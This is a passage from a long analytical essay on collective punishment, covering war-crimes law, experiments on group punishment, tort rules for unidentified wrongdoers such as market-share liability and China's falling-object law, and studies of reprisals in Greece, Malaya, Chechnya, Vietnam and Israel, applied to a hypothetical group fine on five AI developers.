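The appeal judges gave "punishment" a broad meaning that includes fines, confinement and the loss of property or rights. But they distinguished it from attacking people for who they are. Killing villagers because of where they live is a different crime from killing them for supposedly sheltering rebels. The judges found that the Kamajors had chosen their victims for their identity or location, or by chance. They reversed both men's convictions for collective punishment, with one judge dissenting.

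The same definition led to a conviction in a later case. Rebels of the Revolutionary United Front had killed 63 civilians in the town of Kailahun, and the trial judges found that the rebels did so to punish people they took for Kamajors or collaborators. The prosecution had also presented abductions, forced labour and sexual violence as collective punishment, but the judges found no intent to punish in those acts.

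The distinction is hard to apply. The Kamajors had also attacked people accused of collaborating, and the appeal judges treated that accusation as a matter of identity. Serralvo prefers a broader test, under which an authority breaks the ban if it knows that its measures will in practice punish people for what others did. That test may be reasonable for judging a state's conduct, but the Sierra Leone court had rejected a similar one for convicting individuals.

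The definition clearly covers punishing a whole suspect set. If an occupying army fined every household on a street because one of them had cut a military cable, the fines would meet both conditions. The army could not defend them on the ground that one household was certainly guilty.

As of October 2023, the International Criminal Court could not prosecute collective punishment as a distinct crime. Early drafts of the court's founding treaty included it, but negotiators removed it before the final conference in 1998. According to Adriaan Bos, who chaired part of the preparations, states involved in annexing or occupying foreign territory had proposed the deletion. Opinio Juris argues that national courts could still prosecute it, though none had done so under universal jurisdiction, which lets a state try war crimes committed anywhere.

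### What the ban does not cover

The ban doesn't prevent a court from convicting several people who committed a crime together, as long as it judges each person's guilt separately. An occupying army may also impose a curfew for genuine security reasons, even though this burdens innocent residents.

Reprisals fall under separate rules. They are otherwise unlawful acts that one side commits to make its enemy obey the laws of war. The Geneva Conventions prohibit reprisals against the people they protect, whether or not such reprisals work.

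Trade measures between states are generally outside the ban too. Serralvo says that neither the laws of war nor the rule on collective punishment forbids economic sanctions. But states at war may not deprive civilians of things they need to survive, such as food and drinking water. Sanctioning all of another country's technology firms may be unfair to some of them, but that alone doesn't make it a war crime.

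The same is true of the fine on the five developers. The Geneva Conventions protect people during wars and occupations, so a peacetime regulator would not violate them. The developers would have to rely on domestic law, such as the right to a fair hearing. The treaties show how seriously states take the objection in war, when the victims are civilians at the mercy of an army, but they are much weaker evidence of how the objection applies to a moderate fine on a company that can go to court.

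### Why people punish groups anyway

After fans threw fireworks and damaged the stadium at the 2014 Dutch cup final, the authorities fined the football club Ajax €70,000. They also banned all its supporters from matches between the two finalists for three years, although only a handful had caused the damage. Pereira and van Prooijen (2018), in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, use this case to ask why people accept such penalties when most think it unfair to punish the innocent. They suspect that people find it easier to punish a group if they see it as a single unit.

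They tested this in three experiments. Participants rated their support for punishment from 1 to 7, or how severe it should be.

| Experiment | Single offender | Close-knit group | Loose group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism by teenagers at a summer camp | 5.57 | 4.78 | 4.20 |
| Rude gesture in a laboratory | 2.52 | 2.46 | 1.71 |
| Plagiarism in a student assignment | Not tested | 4.78 | 4.33 |

The first experiment comes closest to the problem of an unknown culprit. Just over half of the 203 online participants read that two teenagers from a summer camp had vandalised a village and that nobody could identify them. The campers were friends from the same sports team in one version and strangers whom the organisers had put together in another. Support for punishing everyone was about 0.6 points higher when the campers were friends, although this did not make any one of them more likely to be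 guilty.

In the second experiment, 62 Dutch students watched an actor make a rude gesture behind the experimenter's back. They supported punishing a group of three friends in matching sweaters about as much as punishing a lone offender. The difference in support between punishing the friends and punishing a group of strangers was only just statistically significant, and everyone had seen who made the gesture.

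In the third experiment, 209 online participants read about a student who had copied text into a group assignment. Again, participants wanted a somewhat harsher punishment for a group of friends than for a group of strangers. But the researchers had excluded people who failed to remember how the group was formed, and 24 of them had read about friends while only nine had read about strangers. This imbalance could have distorted the comparison.

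The results are consistent, but the effects are modest, and participants only stated opinions and did not punish anyone. All the close-knit groups were also sports teams or dressed like one, so dislike of such teams could explain part of the difference. Participants may also have assumed that friends knew about the offence or could have stopped it, which would make the harsher judgment more reasonable.

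Pereira and van Prooijen note that people tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. They suggest this could make people more willing to punish outsiders collectively, whether or not they hold those outsiders responsible, but their experiments did not test this idea.

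## Sharing the loss among suspects instead of punishing them

When nobody can identify a wrongdoer, someone innocent has to bear the loss. The victim bears all of it if the courts do nothing, and each innocent suspect bears a part if the courts divide it among the suspects. Supporters of loss-sharing think a court may make the suspects pay without accusing any of them, because a group that contains the wrongdoer has a weaker claim to be spared than the person who was hurt.

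Compensation is limited to the victim's loss, so each suspect pays less than under a full group fine. The first courts to accept the idea avoided much of the unfairness to innocent suspects because all the suspects in their cases had been careless.

### Two careless hunters

In 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two other men, Tice and Simonson. He had walked uphill when a quail rose between them, and both men fired towards him from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and that pellet must have come from just one of the two guns.

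Someone who sues for an injury normally has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused it. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a pellet fired by one of two hunters injured Summers. Each hunter was only 50% likely to have fired it, so under the normal rule Summers would have lost against both. The Supreme Court of California reversed the burden of proof, requiring each hunter to show that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss.

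The judges held both men liable, reasoning that both had been negligent towards Summers and that if one could escape for lack of proof, so could the other. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability. According to Geistfeld's *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, virtually all American jurisdictions accept it.

The rule depends on both men having been careless. The hunter who missed had to pay for an injury he did not cause, but he had fired a shotgun towards a man he could see. The four innocent AI developers did nothing comparable, so the rule would not apply to them unless someone proved that they had been careless too.

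### A surgical team that may know the culprit

Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in 1939. He woke with pain near his right shoulder, and later developed paralysis and muscle wasting there. Doctors who examined him blamed an injury, probably from pressure or strain. Ybarra had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it, and the trial court dismissed his claim.

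The Supreme Court of California revived it in 1944 in *Ybarra v. Spangard*. The judges relied on a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it, such as damage to a healthy shoulder during an appendix operation. They held that everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the equipment that might have injured him, had to explain what they had done.

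Ybarra therefore did not have to prove that each defendant had been careless. The judges thought a trial might clear some of them, but the second trial ended in a judgment against every defendant (*Ybarra v. Spangard*, California Court of Appeal, 1949).

This rule goes further than the one for the hunters, because a nurse who had done nothing wrong might have to pay if she could not explain the injury. The judges answered that everyone in charge of an unconscious patient has a duty to protect him, and that without the rule he could recover damages only if the staff chose to reveal who was at fault. The second argument is convincing if somebody in the room saw what happened, but if nobody did, the innocent staff have no more to reveal than the innocent developers do.

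### Paying by market share

Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic oestrogen that companies sold to prevent miscarriages until American regulators stopped them in 1971. The drug can cause cancer in daughters exposed to it before birth, but only after ten years or more. Sindell had a malignant bladder tumour removed. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken.

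Alternative liability did not fit Sindell's case. Summers had sued both men who could have shot him, but the real manufacturer might not have been among the five companies remaining in her appeal. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California also refused to treat the companies' similar practices as a common plan. It would not make each company liable for the whole industry's safety standards either, partly because the government had largely set them.

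Instead, by four votes to three, the judges created market-share liability:

1. The victim sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug her mother might have taken.
2. A company escapes if it shows that it could not have made the pills. One did so because it had not started making DES until after Sindell was born.
3. Each remaining company pays a part of the damages equal to its share of sales.

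Sindell had alleged that all the companies failed to test the drug properly or warn about it. So market-share liability, like the rule for the hunters, assumed that every defendant had been careless. The majority thought careless companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent patient, and that the companies could insure against it and pass the cost on in their prices.

Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. He was right about any single case, since a company with 10% of the market has a 90% chance of having played no part. The majority answered that, across all cases, each company's payments would roughly match the harm it had done. Richardson also objected that victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer could choose which companies to sue, which would leave them better off than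 victims who could identify it.

### Four firms and a thousand victims

Suppose four firms sell an identical drug, which injures 1,000 people. Each victim loses $100,000, so the total harm is $100 million. No victim can tell which firm made the pills she took.

| Firm | Market share | Victims it injured, on average | Harm it caused | Pays each victim | Pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 400 | $40 million | $40,000 | $40 million |
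| B | 30% | 300 | $30 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| C | 20% | 200 | $20 million | $20,000 | $20 million |
| D | 10% | 100 | $10 million | $10,000 | $10 million |

Firm D pays each of the 1,000 victims a tenth of her loss, although it injured only about 100 of them. Its total bill therefore roughly equals the harm it caused. The match is not exact, because D's pills might by chance have injured 85 people or 115.

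The rule also preserves D's incentive not to sell the drug. If D never sells it, and its customers don't switch to another firm, D prevents $10 million of harm and saves $10 million, whatever the other three do. If a regulator instead fined each of the four firms $100 million if the drug injured anyone, D would pay ten times the harm it caused, and it would save nothing by making its own pills harmless while the others went on injuring people.

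Market-share liability gives D less reason to improve its pills if courts base each firm's share only on sales. If D made them harmless but kept its 10% of the market, the total harm would fall to $90 million and D would still owe $9 million. It would save $1 million by preventing $10 million of harm. Courts can avoid this by excusing firms that took proper care, or by considering how dangerous each firm's product was. Geistfeld favours basing liability on the risk each defendant created, which need not match its sales.

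American courts are divided over the rule. Geistfeld cites a 2005 survey that found no more than 20 jurisdictions had decided whether to adopt it, and nine of those had refused. Many judges think it abandons the principle that people pay only for harm they caused. Geistfeld replies that the victim does prove causation, but against the group rather than against each member.

The calculation is hard to apply to the five AI developers, because sales don't indicate which of them is likely to release a model anonymously. If one developer were behind five such releases and the firms split each $100 million loss equally, that developer would pay $100 million for $500 million of harm. The four innocent firms would pay the other $400 million, and the error would grow with further cases.

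### Objects thrown from Chinese buildings

China makes people share a loss even if they were not careless. In May 2000 an ashtray fell from a residential building and fractured the skull of a man named Hao, who was chatting with a neighbour outside. The injury left him mentally disabled and unable to speak. He could not find out who had thrown the ashtray, so he sued all 22 families in the building. Two proved they had not been there, and the court made the other 20 pay equal shares.

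Article 87 of the Tort Liability Law made this a national rule in July 2010. Liu (2018), in *Socialized Liability in Chinese Tort Law*, explains that victims lacked a well-developed welfare system and that finding the culprit usually cost too much. He sees the rule as part of a wider policy of compensating victims quickly so that their grievances do not threaten social stability.

A single case can have hundreds of suspects. In 2014 a yogurt bottle hit a girl playing outside a tower block in Chongqing and fractured her skull. China Daily (2016) reported that her parents sued all 448 residents from the second floor to the 33rd for a total of 300,000 yuan. If the loss were split equally, each resident, including the culprit, would pay about 670 yuan.

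The Civil Code replaced the 2010 law in 2021. Its article 1254, which appears in Private Law Theory's *English Translation of Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2021), makes the residents pay only as a last resort:

- It forbids throwing things from buildings and makes the culprit liable.
- The police and similar authorities must investigate promptly.
- If an investigation cannot identify the culprit, the occupants who might have done it must contribute, except those who prove that they did not.
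- Occupants who have paid can recover the money from the culprit if he is found later.
- Building managers must take the necessary safety measures and are liable if they fail to.

The Chinese wording separates compensation from blame. The culprit bears "tort liability", while the residents only make up for the loss.

The duty to investigate addressed a weakness in an earlier draft, which did not say who had to investigate. One critic, Zhou, warned that an investigation would hardly get started unless the law named the department responsible (China Daily, 2019). The law professor Wang Liming agreed that the police should take the lead, because throwing objects can be a crime as well as grounds for compensation.

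The exemption is easier to use for people who were out. A family on holiday can show that it did not throw an ashtray, but someone who was at home alone may have no way to prove it, however careful they were. A camera pointing at the windows would help that person, and Liu reports that some building managers have installed cameras. Others collect money for a compensation fund, and neighbours have become more watchful. Liu gives no figures on whether fewer objects now fall. Courts heard 31 criminal cases over falling objects between mid-2016 and 2018, half of them involving deaths, according to South China Morning Post's *China's high-rise litter problem*. The 2010 rule did not end the problem, though there might have been more cases without it.

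Liu says the rule has public support, but people who have to pay may feel differently. In Suining, a metal exercise ball fell from a block of flats and killed a baby. The police went door to door without finding the owner, and a court ordered every household to pay 3,000 yuan (about $439), according to *In China, an exercise ball kills a baby* (South China Morning Post). More than 30 of the 121 households appealed. One of their representatives said the sum was too much for elderly residents, though he agreed the family deserved compensation. Some people online wanted higher payments to make everyone more careful, while others blamed the police, according to *Residents unwilling to pay after falling object kills baby* (That's).

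If all 121 households in Suining paid, the family would receive 363,000 yuan. Suppose cameras costing 60,000 yuan would have identified the culprit. They would have saved the residents about 300,000 yuan as a group, but no single household would spend 60,000 yuan to save 3,000. It therefore makes sense that the Civil Code places a duty on building managers, who can divide the cost among all the households. A Beijing legal expert quoted in China Daily's *Collective fine for death of baby facing appeal* suggested that managers could also buy insurance.

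The Civil Code treats some victims of unknown drivers differently. If a hit-and-run driver's car cannot be traced, a public fund advances the cost of emergency treatment or a funeral, and other drivers in the area do not have to prove where they were. The fund spreads the loss more widely than the residents of a block of flats can, without casting suspicion on anyone. The better argument for charging the neighbours is that they can help prevent the next accident, but there is little evidence for this.

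### Charging everyone for the whole excess

Sharing a loss weakens deterrence because each member pays for only part of the harm it does. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, propose a remedy for cases where an authority can measure the total harm but not how much each participant caused. The authority sets a target, and every participant pays for all of the harm above that target.

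In their example, two factories each put 150 units of pollution into a river and three others put in 100 each. The total is 600, and the target is 500. If nothing changes, each factory owes 100, so the authority collects 500 for an excess of 100.

Suppose each of the two larger factories could cut its pollution by 50 at a cost of 25.

- If the five factories split the bill for the excess equally, a cut of 50 saves the factory that makes it only 10, so it keeps polluting.
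- If each factory pays for the whole excess, the same cut saves it 50, so it makes the cut.

Both larger factories reason this way, so the total falls to 500 and nobody pays anything. A factory gains by cutting even if it expects the other not to, because each unit it cuts reduces its own bill by a full unit. This is the advantage over a single fixed fine, which stays the same until the whole group complies.

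Cooter and Porat think the rule is practical only if the authority can verify the total harm and calculate the right target, and if the group is not too large. They reject Segerson's earlier version, which would also pay every polluter a subsidy when the total fell below the target. With five factories, removing one more unit of pollution would then earn the group five units of subsidy, so together they would clean up far more than was worthwhile.

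The rule is less fair if somebody misjudges. If only one of the larger factories makes its cut, the total is 550 and all five owe 50, including the one that made its cut. For the AI developers, the natural target is no anonymous releases. The rule would then amount to a separate group fine for every release, with the full burden on the four innocent firms.

### Diluted liability

Shared compensation may encourage people to do harm together. Suppose that each wrongdoer gains 40, the victim loses 100 however many take part, and the wrongdoers split the 100 in compensation equally. Someone who acts alone loses 60, and two people acting together lose 10 each. Three gain about 7 each, and four gain 15 each.

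In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) tested a game with this pattern on more than 200 people. Four players in each group of five chose between a harmless option and a more profitable one that wiped out the fifth player's earnings. In the version without a background story, when players had to compensate the victim, very few were willing to do harm alone or with one other person, but 92% were willing if two others joined in, and 96% if three did. These percentages were higher than when there was no liability. Players also rated the harm as fairer when more people took part, perhaps because the victim received full compensation.

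Most players chose the harmful option even without knowing what the others would do. This result is a serious warning about offences in which extra culprits do no extra damage. It applies less to drugs like DES, where each additional sale can injure another patient and increase the total damages. The experiment also charged nothing to people who abstained. But when innocent suspects share the cost, even a lone culprit pays only part of it, which is why the guilty AI developer would still profit.

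A court that merely divides the loss also gives witnesses little reason to come forward, since it cannot use overextraction.

### Members who cannot pay

Suppose firm C, with 20% of the drug market, goes bankrupt. If each firm owes only its own share, every victim receives $80,000 of her $100,000 loss. If the firms are jointly liable, she can collect the full amount from any solvent firm, and the richest will probably pay the most.

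In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California limited each firm's liability to its own share, because joint liability would make payment depend on what a company could afford rather than how likely it was to be responsible. The court also refused to raise the remaining firms' shares to cover missing and bankrupt firms, which would have increased firm A's payment from $40,000 to $50,000 per victim. This keeps each firm's payments close to the harm it caused, but leaves victims to bear the uncovered loss.

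Richardson warned in *Sindell* that courts would make companies pay because they were rich. *Brown* reduced that danger but did not remove it, since victims still have little reason to sue a company with no money.

Very large losses can exceed what the whole group can pay. If the anonymous release had done $10 billion of damage, each of the five developers would owe $2 billion. A developer with only $500 million could pay just a quarter of its share and would have little financial reason to worry about the rest. Insurance pools, such as those for nuclear plants, can cover more than a single firm could. But money can't bring back a patient who died because a hospital's computers failed, so compensation is a poor substitute for preventing such harms.

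### When there is no group to charge

All these rules require a known group of suspects. Perry (2022), in *The Unidentified Wrongdoer*, examines cases in which the victim cannot identify even the group the culprit belongs to, such as an assault by a stranger or an anonymous attack online. One solution is to make a third party liable unless it reveals who the culprit was. Perry notes that most countries outside the United States apply this rule to products from unidentified manufacturers.

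A regulator could apply the same rule to the website that hosted the anonymous AI model. The site would owe compensation only if it failed to name the uploader, so it would have a reason to check its users' identities before accepting their files. The five developers would not have to pay for a release that four of them had nothing to do with.

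## What reprisals in occupations and civil wars did to resistance

Armies have often punished whole villages for attacks by people they could not find. These cases test collective punishment under extreme conditions, since villagers lost their homes and lives, whereas the AI developers in the hypothetical case would lose money. Villagers could also sometimes take refuge with an armed group fighting the authority, so whether they gained by staying out of the resistance depended on whether that was safer than joining it.

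### When joining the rebels is safer

Kalyvas (2006) argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* that indiscriminate violence usually backfires in such wars. A dictator without armed rivals may be able to frighten people into passivity, but in a civil war the other side can offer them protection.

Suppose an army shoots villagers at random after every attack, so that a man who stays at home has a 20% chance of dying within a year. If the partisans can hide him and warn him of raids, his risk with them may be only 15%, so the reprisals give him a reason to join. If the partisans are few and the army is pursuing them closely, joining might carry a 50% risk, and he would be safer at home despite the same reprisals.

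Something like the first situation arose in occupied Poland, where members of the underground often had better identity papers than other people and had prepared answers for the police. If the Germans caught them in a round-up, the organisation tried to get them out or gave their families money for bribes. People with no link to the underground often took less care because they expected their innocence to protect them.

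Kalyvas calls this effect reverse discrimination, and he found it in Greece too. A man who had seen a German arrest list went to warn the people on it. One of them, a former Communist, saw no reason to flee because he had left the party. The Germans executed him, while the active Communists escaped.

Helping the army can also be more dangerous than doing nothing, especially if the troops leave afterwards. In Bangladesh in 1971, a volunteer guided a Pakistani column to a rebel hideout. He came home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped.

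Kalyvas reduces the argument to two questions: whether the army punishes individuals or groups, and whether the rebels can protect civilians from it.

| | Rebels can protect civilians | Rebels cannot protect civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Army punishes individuals | Unclear, or stalemate | Civilians side with the army |
| Army punishes groups | Civilians side with the rebels | Civilians side with the army |

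An army therefore loses no support by punishing groups as long as the rebels are too weak to protect anyone. Group punishment also takes less effort in the short run than finding the guilty. The German command told its units in the Soviet Union to keep order through "suitable draconian measures" instead of asking for more troops. Kalyvas expects armies to become more selective as a war goes on and the drawbacks become obvious.

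He supports the argument with dozens of wars but calls it a conjecture, because few researchers had compared similar places with and without such violence. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, adds that much of the evidence comes from victims who became rebels. People who considered joining but decided against it rarely appear in the record.

### German reprisals in Greece

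German commanders in several occupied countries set quotas for reprisals. In Serbia they ordered the deaths of 100 Serbs for every German killed. Many commanders filled the quota mainly with Jewish men who were already prisoners. At Šabac, troops who were mostly Austrian shot Jewish refugees from Austria in reprisal for an attack by Serbian partisans. Such killings had almost no connection with the offence, and a Serbian village's behaviour could neither cause nor prevent them.

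Greece is a better test, because the Germans used reprisals there both when the partisans were weak and when they were strong. In October 1941, after a new and very small partisan group had killed German soldiers, German troops burned two northern villages, Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia, and shot all 207 male inhabitants.

The surrounding villages turned against the partisans. With German permission, their men formed militias and set up watch posts to stop partisans from coming in for supplies. They caught a few and handed them over. One partisan was hanged after his cousin's husband denounced him. Kalyvas interviewed a woman whose uncle had led the partisan group and whose father was among the men the Germans shot. She said the people of Kerdilia held her uncle responsible for the massacre and would have skinned him alive. Resistance in northern Greece faded that winter.

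By 1943 the partisans were strong enough to protect some civilians and punish informers, and reprisals no longer had this effect. In March 1944 the Germans announced that they would hang three residents of the nearest village after any act of sabotage. The village could escape in two ways:

- The culprits were under arrest within 48 hours.
- There was proof that the villagers had actively discouraged sabotage.

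In principle, this answered the objection that innocent people cannot avoid collective punishment, but villagers who warned the Germans had to live among the partisans after the troops left. That spring a German field commander reported that reprisals had no noticeable effect because the army did not stay in the areas it punished. Hermann Neubacher, a senior German diplomat, complained after one massacre that its political effect far outweighed that of all Germany's anti-Communist propaganda.

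Some villagers tried to restrain the partisans. In April 1944 the people of Malandreni learned that partisans planned to ambush a visiting German officer, and they asked the local Communist Party to have the ambush called off. The regional party boss refused, replying that other villages had joined the partisans after the Germans burned them. He apparently expected a reprisal to bring in recruits.

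Other fighters held back under the threat of reprisals. Kalyvas found a few Greek villages that persuaded partisans to suspend their attacks. The Norwegian resistance decided in 1943 to avoid direct assaults because it expected the harm to civilians from reprisals to outweigh anything the attacks achieved. Collective punishment can therefore lead civilians to restrain fighters, but only if the fighters care about those civilians or depend on their help.

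The contrast between 1941 and 1943–44 fits Kalyvas's theory, but more than the partisans' strength had changed. Germany was winning the war in 1941 and losing it by 1944, which made siding with the Germans less attractive regardless of their reprisal policy.

The number of partisan groups can also be a misleading measure of resistance. Lyall gives the example of Liakhovo, a village in occupied Russia whose elder was killed by partisans after he joined German soldiers in robbing their base. After the partisans also destroyed a German convoy, German tanks flattened the village. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. According to the historian Alexander Hill, whose work Lyall cites, this was because existing bands had split up when large groups became too dangerous, so the increase does not show that the reprisals backfired. Hill concludes that German repression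 held the partisans down until autumn 1943.

### Tanjong Malim

In British-ruled Malaya, the authorities punished the town of Tanjong Malim partly to make its residents talk. On 25 March 1952, communist guerrillas had killed an assistant district officer, a public works engineer and ten others in an ambush nearby. Hansard (1952), the official record of the British Parliament, reports that the authorities then confined residents indoors for 22 hours a day, barred them from leaving the town and cut their weekly rice ration from about 6⅔ pounds to 4.

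The High Commissioner, General Gerald Templer, then sent householders forms asking what they knew. A few days later, on 9 April, he relaxed the curfew and restored the ration. Hansard records that the forms had already led to some arrests by then.

The ambushers were presumably in the jungle, so the townspeople were not plausible suspects in the killings. They were closer to the slaves of Pedanius Secundus, whom the Romans punished for failing to prevent a murder. But some residents were probably supplying the guerrillas, and since the government did not know which ones, all the townspeople were plausible suspects in that offence.

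The police arrested 32 people because of the forms, but only three were still in detention on 28 May, according to Hansard. The figures do not show why the police let the other 29 go. The information may have been too weak to justify holding them, or some residents may have named neighbours they disliked. A Member of Parliament called the operation "futile as well as barbarous". The government replied that it had also wanted to keep rice from the guerrillas.

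Critics pointed out that residents might have had good reason to keep quiet. Woodrow Wyatt, a Labour MP, argued that the guerrillas would murder informers whom the authorities could not protect. The Spectator's *A Crime and a Curfew* (1952) made the same point and noted that most residents were innocent. Sending forms to all householders may have reduced the danger, because the guerrillas could not easily tell who had informed. But the government could have sent the forms without confining the whole town.

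The Colonial Secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, denied that the food restrictions were a punishment, but said the measures as a whole should show residents that the government would not tolerate their failure to help. According to Hansard, he told Parliament on 30 April that the government had received useful information but that it was too soon to judge the full results. If attacks later fell, the cause could have been either hunger among the guerrillas or fear among the residents.

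Other places besides Tanjong Malim faced such measures. After 32 attacks near Sungei Pelek in 11 months, the government cut the rice ration there by 40% for a fortnight, according to Hansard's *Security Measures Sungie Pelak*. In August 1952 it detained 62 villagers from Permatang Tinggi. By the following February it had freed 37 of them and deported 21 to China (Hansard, 1953).

The outcome of the war does not show whether these measures worked either. Britain and its local allies defeated the guerrillas, but historians disagree about why. Stubbs's 2025 review, *Debating the Malayan Emergency*, describes a now dominant view that forced resettlement turned the war against the guerrillas between mid-1950 and mid-1952, so that they were already losing when Templer punished Tanjong Malim. Stubbs disputes this view, and other historians give Templer's leadership more of the credit, but neither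 explanation isolates the effect of punishing one town.

### Random shelling in Chechnya

Lyall tried to isolate that kind of effect in Chechnya, where Russian forces were fighting separatist rebels. He studied 159 artillery strikes on or near towns and villages between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes came from two bases with 147 settlements in range, and hit 73 of those settlements.

The shelling was close to random. About 71% of it came from a base that followed a Russian doctrine of firing at unpredictable times and places to disrupt rebel movements. Lyall attributes most of the rest to drunk soldiers and accidents. He used ten characteristics, such as population, altitude and earlier rebel attacks, to match each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled. He then compared the average number of attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

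| | Attacks before | Attacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar villages not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |
| Difference due to shelling | | | −0.51 |

Attacks were falling slightly anyway, so Lyall subtracts the change in the unshelled villages. The remaining drop of 0.51 attacks per strike is about 24% of the original level in the shelled villages. Over all 159 strikes, this comes to about 81 fewer attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136.

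Lyall estimates that the drop saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied Chechen fighters. The shells killed at least 265 people, nearly four for each life saved.

The rebels might have moved their attacks elsewhere, so Lyall also checked neighbouring villages. Attacks fell by about 7% near shelled villages and 6% near unshelled ones, so he found no sign that the violence had moved. He also tested whether rebels were waiting to take revenge, but a first attack was most likely within two weeks of a strike and became less likely after that.

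The result is strong evidence that shelling can reduce attacks for a time, but weak evidence about whether the threat of punishment deters them. The shells fell at random on peaceful and hostile villages, so a village gained no safety by keeping the rebels out. Something other than safety as a reward for staying peaceful must explain the drop in attacks.

Lyall suggests that shelling may have made it harder for rebels to move and get supplies, or that residents may have blamed the rebels and pressed them to stop. The first explanation seems more likely here. The doctrine was meant to restrict movement, and unexploded shells made some forests unusable. Villagers often petitioned the Russian authorities and blamed drunken soldiers, which suggests that they did not see the shelling as a response to rebel attacks.

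The study also followed each village for only 90 days. An angry survivor could wait longer than that before retaliating, or join rebels in another district so that his family wouldn't be shelled again. Lyall himself warns against using effects over three months to draw conclusions about who wins a war.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Two studies of American bombing in South Vietnam found the opposite. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas used American assessments of who controlled each hamlet at different dates, and found that bombing shifted control towards the communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong. The main difficulty is that pilots were more likely to bomb hamlets that the government was already losing. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing similar hamlets and by using statistical methods designed to separate cause from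 effect.

Dell and Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, made a cleaner comparison, using nearly identical hamlets in the Vietnam War. The American military turned answers to questions about each hamlet into a numerical score, then rounded it to one of five security grades. A hamlet just below a rounding threshold got a worse grade than a similar one just above it, which made air strikes more likely. Bombing increased the Viet Cong's military and political activity, weakened local government, and made people less active in non-communist civic groups. These results apply to hamlets near the thresholds, and the effect may have been different in places firmly under one side's control.

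A hamlet's grade depended on conditions in the hamlet as a whole, so a family could not protect itself by staying out of the war. It could seek protection from the Viet Cong, which had its own army and local administration. According to Kalyvas, the Viet Cong also used the bombardment as a punishment, sending people who had evaded its taxes for "reeducation" in hamlets that the government was shelling.

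Expense alone does not explain why the Americans and their allies did not do more to find the guilty. One American adviser said that forces in his province had fired half a million dollars' worth of artillery shells at unobserved targets in a month. The province's whole budget for gathering information was $300.

Very heavy bombardment may have worked differently. In Dinh Tuong province, Lyall notes, massive shelling drove people out of the countryside and into government camps, which broke up the Viet Cong's support networks. One Viet Cong member said people hated the Americans but were also frightened. If so, the shelling weakened the guerrillas by emptying the villages they relied on, even if the people who fled had not changed sides.

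### Demolishing the homes of attackers' families

Israel has demolished Palestinian homes for different reasons, which allows an unusually direct test of the link between act and penalty. Punitive demolitions destroy the home of someone who carried out or organised an attack. Precautionary demolitions destroy a house because of its location, for example because gunmen could fire from it, regardless of what its owner has done.

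Neither is a case of an unknown culprit, so the results say more about threats to an attacker's relatives than about punishing every suspect.

Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared demolitions with the number of suicide attackers from each Palestinian district during the uprising that began in 2000. They measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in demolitions, a typical amount of variation in the data.

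- More punitive demolitions led to about 12% fewer suicide attackers from an average district.
- More precautionary demolitions led to about 49% more.

A standard deviation may represent a different number of houses for each kind of demolition, so the percentages do not compare the effects of demolishing a single house. But the two kinds had opposite effects in the same conflict and period, so differences between wars cannot explain the contrast. The army may have cleared houses where it already expected trouble, which could still explain part of the increase after precautionary demolitions.

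The deterrent effect of punitive demolitions was also local and faded with time. The study counted only suicide attacks, so it cannot show whether the demolitions led to more shootings or greater support for armed groups. The Israeli military suspended the practice in 2005 after criticism and doubts about whether it worked, and resumed it in 2014.

### Why the results differ

The demolition study is the best evidence that the link between act and penalty matters. A potential attacker could protect his family's home from a punitive demolition by not attacking, but he had no way to prevent a precautionary one. The link was weak in both Chechnya and Vietnam, so it cannot explain why bombardment had opposite effects in the two wars.

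The strength of the rebels better explains that contrast. The Chechen rebels had an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 fighters at the start of the Russian operation but only 500 to 750 by 2005, so they could offer less and less protection. The Viet Cong governed large areas and could offer much more. This fits Kalyvas's theory, but Lyall points out that rebels may be weak because the government has used indiscriminate violence against them. Their weakness would then be a result of the policy rather than a condition for its success.

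Whether people can safely give information also depends on who controls the territory. Informing was much less dangerous around Kerdilia in 1941 than in partisan country in 1944. Kalyvas revised one part of this account in a later review, *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), where he accepts that armies do not get all or even most of their information from local people denouncing one another. An army with other sources has less need to threaten a whole village.

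People who can leave have another way to avoid the penalty. Families in Dinh Tuong went to government camps, while others in similar danger joined the rebels. Five AI developers facing a group fine might likewise move to a country that did not impose it.

The amount of violence may also matter. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a study by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov, who analysed Chechnya month by month from 2000 to 2012 and then data from 71 other countries. The Chechen data covered 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence. He concluded that a government does worst when it uses some repression but not enough to overwhelm the rebels. Localities averaged fewer than one rebel attack in months that followed no government violence. That figure alone proves little, since governments have less reason to use force in places that are already peaceful.

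Researchers have also measured different outcomes over different periods. Lyall counted attacks over three months, while the Vietnam studies looked at who controlled a hamlet and how its institutions fared. An army could reduce attacks for a few months and still lose control of the population. According to *Killing Civilians in Civil War*, no theory yet explains when the coercive effects of indiscriminate violence outweigh the harm it does to the side using it.

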